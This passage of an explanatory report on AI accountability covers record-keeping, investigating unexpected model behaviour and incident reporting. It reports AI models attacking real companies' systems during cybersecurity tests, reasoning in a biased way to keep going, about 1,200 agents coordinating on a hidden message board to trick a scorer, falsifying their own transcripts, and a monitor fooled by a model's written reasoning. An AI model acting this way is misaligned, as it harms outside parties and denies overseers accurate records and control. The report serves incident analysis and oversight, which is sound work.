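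Staff also learned that some of their beliefs were wrong. The contractor company's expert had written the criteria for judging safety documents, but a blind test against an early version of the model revealed errors in the expert's judgements. The tax agency realised that some people under 35 had moved house rather than ignored its letters, so it switched to email, and more of them paid on time.

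The hospital's discovery is the most relevant to record-keeping. Nurses were too busy to walk round the waiting area and check on patients regularly, as the official procedure required, but the developers had designed the system on the assumption that they did. Documentation that relied on the official procedure would have described a safeguard that did not exist. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, makes the general point that everyday practice only partly follows management's rules. At the bank, a rule that clerks must read the file before approving a refusal is similarly weak evidence that they do.

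The study is limited because most of the 11 people had built or managed the systems, and the researchers chose projects that had made real efforts to explain their AI. One of its successes is also questionable. The tax agency combined a neural network with a random forest (a collection of decision trees) and used the forest to show staff which features mattered. That explanation can describe the forest accurately, but it leaves out whatever the neural network contributed to the prediction.

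In *Holding AI to Account*, Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022) used ethnography, the close observation of people at work, to study breast cancer screening and the meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment. They describe how clinicians make their actions understandable to colleagues and to the hospital. Clinicians give formal accounts, such as meeting minutes, which stay the same for every reader, and situated accounts, which they fit to the listener and the moment and can rephrase if the listener looks puzzled. Colleagues usually need no account, because they share training and expectations.

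Formal accounts are the easiest of these for software to produce. But clinicians remain answerable for the diagnosis, so they have to turn the software's explanation into one of their own. A bank clerk who has to defend a refusal to a customer must do much the same.

Procter and colleagues also discuss a study of a Californian psychiatric clinic in the 1950s, in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel found that patients' files lacked information that seemed important. The staff could still use the files because they knew the patients, each other and the clinic's routines. An ombudsman has none of this knowledge, and the bank may lose it when its clerks and engineers leave. Records for outsiders therefore have to include details that staff may think too obvious to write down.

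### What records cost

Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who worked with or managed algorithmic systems. Most (87%) said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, but 16% had found problems in the records, such as missing details and inconsistencies, and 23% said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One participant described people who changed large numbers of entries to meet their targets and changed them back after the audit. The researchers recruited participants online, and most had five years' experience or less, so the survey is better evidence that these problems occur than of how often they occur.

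Logs that nobody can alter would expose that trick, and Khatchadourian and Franco use them in their tests. But permanent logs increase the threat to privacy. A record of the refund complaint contains details of the customer's finances and of everything the clerk did, and a manager could later use it to measure how fast she works. Only 18% of those surveyed considered such reuse a concern. The usual protections are to record only what is needed to answer likely questions, restrict who can read the record and delete it on a fixed date. For complaints, that date should fall after the customer's last chance to complain.

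Storage is a smaller problem. The assistant may read 30 documents for each complaint, but most of them, such as price lists and standard contracts, are the same for thousands of customers. The bank can keep one copy of each version and log only a reference to it.

A provider may refuse to reveal its instructions or model because they are trade secrets. It can show them to an authority or a court instead of the customer, as in the Dun & Bradstreet case. A cryptographic commitment of the kind Kroll and colleagues describe can also prove which file was in use without revealing it.

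Companies also worry that detailed records would help people game the system. A customer who knew which phrases raised a complaint's score could use them even if the charge was correct. This is a reason to be careful about publishing the records, but hardly a reason not to keep them, since the bank can give the ombudsman the full log and the customer only the part about her own case. The risk also varies with the input. It is higher for phrases, which anyone can copy, than for missed payments, because an applicant who avoids them to raise her credit score also becomes a better borrower.

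The last drawback is the time people spend writing documents that nobody reads. A bank can find out which documents matter by picking an old refusal every few months and asking someone outside the team to reconstruct how it was made. If she can't establish which contract the model read, the bank knows to start recording that. If nobody opens a particular report in several of these exercises and no law requires it, the bank can probably stop writing it.

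## Investigating unexpected behaviour after deployment

A bank with complete records can reconstruct what its assistant did and still not know why. Suppose that in June the assistant starts promising customers refunds that the bank does not owe them. The logs contain every promise, and the staff can think of several explanations. To choose between them, they need to

1. preserve the records, and the version of the system that misbehaved, before repairing anything,
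2. reconstruct the order of events, including any recent changes,
3. list rival causes and write down what each one predicts,
4. rerun the same cases with one factor changed at a time,
5. test the favoured cause on something new, and
6. state what they still do not know.

Preserving the evidence conflicts with repairing the system quickly. Switching the assistant off protects customers and leaves the evidence intact, whereas rewriting its instructions may remove the conditions that produced the promises. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that has reported a serious incident involving its high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

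At the bank, two changes came shortly before the trouble. On 1 June staff told the assistant to be generous with unhappy customers, and on 2 June the provider updated the model. The false promises began on 3 June. Staff therefore put 200 saved complaints through all four combinations and count the false promises:

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 3 |
| New model | 2 | 31 |

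Neither change did much harm alone. The promises fell from 31 to 2 in the test of the instructions and to 3 in the test of the model. An investigator who ran only one test would have found one real cause and missed the other, blaming the bank after the first test or the provider after the second.

Staff could test the explanation by predicting that the assistant also waives late fees too readily, then checking complaints about late fees that nobody has looked at yet. If the assistant handles those correctly, the problem is narrower than they thought.

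Reproducing rare behaviour can take many reruns. If an assistant makes a false promise in 2% of runs, 20 reruns have only a 33% chance of producing one (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33), and it takes about 150 to raise the chance to 95%. An engineer who reruns a case five times and sees nothing wrong therefore has little evidence that the assistant doesn't make false promises.

### Where a cause can lie

The staff thought of the instructions and the model because those had just changed. A fuller list has at least five entries:

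| Kind of cause | Example at the bank | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | One server runs the model incorrectly | Send the same text to several servers |
| Instructions | "Be generous with unhappy customers" | Remove the sentence |
| Training | The provider rewarded answers that users liked | Compare the previous version of the model |
| Internal processing | The model treats any complaint as proof of a mistake | Suppress the relevant feature |
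| Surroundings | The search finds an old price list | Replace the document |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, since training often shapes the internal processing that produces the behaviour. Which explanation an investigator needs depends on their purpose. The provider has to know how training led to the behaviour to avoid repeating the mistake, while someone monitoring the current model may find it more useful to know about the internal feature.

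### Two failures in 2025

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse, and some suspected Anthropic of weakening the model to save money at busy times. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, Anthropic denied doing so and blamed three overlapping infrastructure bugs.

The first bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 until a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour. The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so the answer to an English question could contain Thai or Chinese characters. The third bug was in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. It sometimes caused the step that selects the next token to discard the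 most probable token.

In the third case, the model worked correctly but other software then discarded its result, so a sparse autoencoder or an attribution graph would have shown the usual features leading to the right token. Studying the model's parameters would not have revealed the first bug, because a researcher would have loaded the same parameters onto a properly configured machine and got good answers. Asking Claude would not have helped either, because it had no information about which server it was running on.

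Anthropic's routine tests also missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different machines, which made users' reports look contradictory. The compiler bug could disappear when engineers switched on debugging tools.

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April and published two explanations, the fuller of which was *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The servers were running the model as intended, but OpenAI believed that several changes in training had together caused the problem by weakening the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. One of these changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down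 ratings, which can favour flattery because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

Restoring the old version stopped the behaviour, which is strong evidence that the update caused it. It is much weaker evidence that the ratings were responsible, because the rollback removed every change in the update at once. To separate the effects of the changes, OpenAI would have had to train versions that each left one out. It described its account of how the changes contributed as an early assessment.

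Some of OpenAI's testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery, the other results were good, and the users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI released it. Examining the model's internals might have helped, since researchers could have compared its features before and after the update, as Wang and colleagues later did with badly trained versions of GPT-4o.

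### Anthropic's explanation in July 2026

In the hardest recent case to explain, Claude models broke into real companies' computers. This happened during testing, not in a product, but it harmed outsiders. Anthropic published two rather different explanations about six weeks apart.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents and described its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each incident, a model was attempting an exercise in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret data. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the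 company that built the exercises.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software on a public site. After 15 outside systems installed it, the model entered a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company but stopped when it recognised that the company was real. Neither of the two companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything.

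Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay more with the software that runs the tests (the harness) and how the tests were run than with the model's own tendencies. In its account, Claude attacked real systems because it believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were part of the exercise.

Some facts in the same post fitted this account badly. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that releasing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, but its later reasoning dismissed this concern. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real and carried on. Anthropic said that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, but kept its overall verdict.

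### A fourth incident and a second explanation

In September, Anthropic withdrew part of the July explanation. It now thought that the models had also misbehaved, by interpreting the evidence in a biased way to justify continuing and by recklessly pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic regretted having made strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

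It had also missed an incident, because the AI agent it relied on in July to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set in which the models could also reach the internet. Staff found this set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator. In the missed incident, which took place in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into somebody else's machine. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but a fault in the harness prevented it from ending the task. It tried to end the task seven more times before the run ended, and the break-in happened between those attempts.

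Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan selected. This review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

How reassuring this is depends on the AI models reading the transcripts, which can wrongly accept the reasoning of the model they are checking. When Anthropic ran an existing monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the claim in the model's written reasoning that the internet was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. The large search used a different procedure and found the Mythos 5 incident, but it could have missed a less obvious case with equally persuasive reasoning.

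### Did Claude believe it was in a simulation?

Mythos 5 constantly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. The July explanation was that the model believed this and acted as it did because of that belief. If so, the model should have been unable to tell that the evidence was real, and stronger evidence should have changed its behaviour.

The researchers tested the first prediction by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real during the run. The model could recognise evidence of real systems, but something about the run made it interpret the same evidence differently.

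To test the second prediction, they restarted the run from points just before the harmful decisions, each time changing the information given to the model. At one of these points, when they added signs of a real internet, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Whatever evidence it was given, it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns. It stopped releasing the software by the original route only when told outright that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

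Reminding the model which systems it was allowed to access also worked, but only briefly. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its input, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came after the reminder. Having already started on a plan seems to have mattered more than any belief the model had about where it was.

The researchers also asked the model whether its actions could affect real systems. When they described the question as private, 27% of its answers acknowledged the possibility, compared with 13% otherwise. Natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English, showed signs of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions where the model wrote that the environment was simulated. Anthropic considers the autoencoder evidence weak, but the conclusion rests mainly on the reruns.

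Similar tests on Opus 4.7 pointed to another cause. That model accepted that its target was real but assumed it had permission. It acted against the company in about 69% of reruns, and a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed this. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The two models behaved similarly for different reasons, so a warning that would have stopped one might not have stopped the other.

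Reruns also weakened one of the July post's reasons for cautious optimism, the research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had seen in only one run. When the researchers restarted that run from the moment the model had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic could not tell whether it would have stopped later in the other reruns.

One test suggested a simple remedy, which was to tell the research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty. When the researchers did this and restarted the model from the point at which its target disappeared, it ended the task within four turns every time.

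### Re-enactments and their limits

A rerun includes everything the model did before the restart, so Anthropic also built new exercises. These had no solution inside the permitted area and took place on a simulated internet. Mythos 5 did at least one severely harmful thing, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

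These figures are better for ranking models than for predicting how often they would cause harm. The program that ran the exercises was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often such impossible tasks come up in ordinary use. A more fundamental problem is that the exercises were simulations. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of its surroundings was fake, and this time it was right. Such exercises therefore can't easily test whether a model would wrongly believe that a real environment is simulated.

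Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the British government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, so a mistaken connection can't be the cause.

UK AISI reported 19 cases in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5, but most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. They still show that removing the misconfiguration alone would not have made Mythos 5 behave well. The January incident shows that a faulty harness can also lead a more reluctant model to misbehave.

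### The training decision

Anthropic did not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning. It did find milder examples in training, such as a model deciding that a forbidden shortcut was fine because the tests would not check for it. But these did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding them.

It did identify a decision that probably made matters worse. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained on tasks meant to teach it about limits, such as one that had become impossible and rewarded only accepting failure. The second was trained without these tasks and was also discouraged from asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake.

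A later experiment supports this. The researchers trained another version from the same half-trained model, using a wider range of such tasks, and scored how biased its reasoning was from 1 to 10 (most biased). It averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't claim that the decision explains the whole difference between Mythos 5 and newer models.

All five kinds of cause are present in this case. The infrastructure had an open connection, the instructions stated that there was none and set no limits, some of what the model had learned in training about stopping had been lost, the model reasoned towards continuing, and its surroundings mixed real systems with invented ones. July's explanation was true but incomplete. None of the four incidents would have happened without the open connection, but the connection can't explain why a model wrote that an act would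 be wrong and then did it.

### Six days at OpenAI

Anthropic investigated itself and had corrected its account by September. Outsiders had less evidence for deciding whether to believe either version. OpenAI's incident at Hugging Face is a better test of what an independent investigation can add.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes work at OpenAI's offices over six days in July and August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, a non-profit organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that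 they could trick it.

The investigators at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data, and they revised their findings substantially. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files. To check that this larger set of transcripts was reasonably complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that it covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

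Agents had deliberately falsified some of the entries in about 7% of the transcripts (more than 96, according to Greenblatt's 2026 summary of the report), so the record did not match what they had done. All the falsifications the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The investigators looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule out tampering too well hidden to detect. An agent with enough access to its own records may be able to change them, so the organisation needs to keep a copy where the agent can't reach it.

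Wijk and colleagues could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident ran on the same model. The model's analyses contained errors that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript was being analysed. One analysis did not make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have detected a lie.

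They could not query the internal research model responsible for roughly 95% of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers had no access either. Deactivating the model may have been sensible for security, but it ruled out the kind of rerun from which Anthropic had learned that its first explanation was incomplete. The report can therefore describe the reasons the agents wrote down but cannot test them.

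### Independent of whom?

METR took no payment, although OpenAI supplied computing worth about $400,000 for the analysis. OpenAI also set the dates that the investigators could examine, agreed with them on seven questions, and could redact any non-public information. It allowed them to publish only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. In return, the investigators could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they wrote that it had not, apart from a few redactions marked in the text.

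Critics thought these terms were too restrictive for an investigation that OpenAI could present to the public as independent. They objected that the agents' misconduct had begun before the agreed dates and continued after them, and that a company that dislikes a report can choose not to invite the same investigators again. Some wanted a law requiring companies to give investigators access and editorial freedom like those of official air-crash investigators.

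The investigators partly agree. They wrote that METR depends on good relations with companies and that they were aware they might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. These concerns influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. They deserve credit for admitting this, and the admission confirms that the pressure exists.

The narrow scope mattered most for the question of cause. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its planned repairs would work. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to cover such questions, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. Its agreement with Anthropic is closer to what it wants. That agreement lasts eight weeks, can be extended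 and allows employees to share confidential information.

More time does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research, rather than an incident. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that evidence had been redacted.

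Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for judging whether an AI system might escape human control, so other researchers need to see the evidence, not just a verdict. By contrast, an accountant can certify a company's books without publishing every invoice, because accountants agree on how to check them. Anthropic's two explanations support Cotra's point. The company released the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone who doubts its interpretation can try another.

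### Who must hear about it

A company may prefer to investigate quietly. Whether it can depends on what happened and where.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner for deaths or major disruption. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Like the right to an explanation in Article 86, this duty will apply to few systems until December 2027.

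Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce this duty. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers make the Commission a forum in Bovens's full sense. It may have less power over a research model that nobody has put on the European market, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

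The bank with the overgenerous assistant would probably not have to report anything under the AI Act. But if the assistant had shown customers each other's accounts, the bank would normally have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours under the GDPR.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition of a critical safety incident concerns deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company whose models broke into several businesses could therefore still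 argue that it had nothing to report.

Other forums can ask questions without waiting for a report. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Senators can question a company in public and change the law, but they can't order it to compensate anyone.

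The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that the state sued on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. California alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, which it still has to prove. Unlike METR, the state does not need an invitation to investigate. In an American civil case, each side can ask the court to make the other hand over documents and answer questions under oath, although OpenAI may fight to keep trade secrets out of public view.

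METR's investigators wanted to know what the agents did and why, whereas foreseeability in the lawsuit depends on what OpenAI knew beforehand. Greenblatt mentions that, according to OpenAI's presentation, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before the attack. This was outside the scope of the investigation, but it could be the most important fact in the lawsuit.

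### The cause a company prefers

An organisation that explains its own failure has a stake in the conclusion. The bank would rather blame its false promises on the provider's update, while the provider would rather blame the bank's instructions. Since the failure required both the update and the instructions, each organisation could publish an accurate report that left out its own contribution.

The July explanation was favourable to Anthropic, which may be one reason the company gave it. It attributed much of the fault to a misunderstanding with a contractor, and the post contrasted the incidents with OpenAI's, in which the models had broken out of isolation. Haste may also have contributed, since Anthropic published a week after starting its review and says that it wanted to disclose quickly. Outsiders cannot tell how much each factor mattered. To its credit, Anthropic later published a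 less flattering account, which included a training decision that it could have kept private.

The second account also came from an interested party. Anthropic cites the incidents as a reason for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI, a policy it favours. It also says they are not a new kind of misalignment, since it had reported milder forms before. Customers may find this reassuring, but a lawyer for one of the companies Claude attacked could use it to argue that Anthropic should have foreseen the incidents.

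Every investigator has interests, but an organisation can reduce how much they bias the findings. If investigators write down the possible causes, and the results they would expect from each, before running any tests, it is harder to drop an unwelcome cause later. Someone outside the responsible team, and ideally outside the company, should choose which cases to examine. Publishing the reruns that did not support the favoured cause helps readers judge the ones that did.

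### When to act on an explanation

How good an explanation has to be depends on what the organisation wants to do with it. An organisation needs very little explanation of a system's behaviour to stop it. Anthropic, for example, halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it noticed that some models might have reached the internet, before it had confirmed any incidents. If the suspicion had been wrong, the halt would have delayed the tests by a few days.

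To fix unexpected behaviour, developers need to find a cause they can remove to stop it, even if they can't fully explain the behaviour. OpenAI could withdraw the update that made its model flatter users without knowing which part of the update was responsible, and cutting off internet access was the right response to Anthropic's incidents under either explanation.

Before an organisation restarts the system or tells a regulator that the problem is over, it also needs to know what else could trigger the same behaviour. If Anthropic had stopped at its July explanation, it could have secured its test environments and considered the matter closed, even though the same model overstepped its limits in Britain using an internet connection that somebody had deliberately given it.

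The bank could switch its assistant back on with the old instructions, under which the new model made only two false promises in 200 complaints. It should first tell the provider what it found. It should also test every later change to the instructions against the same complaints, because the new model still makes more false promises when told to be generous, and the next person to edit the instructions may not know that.
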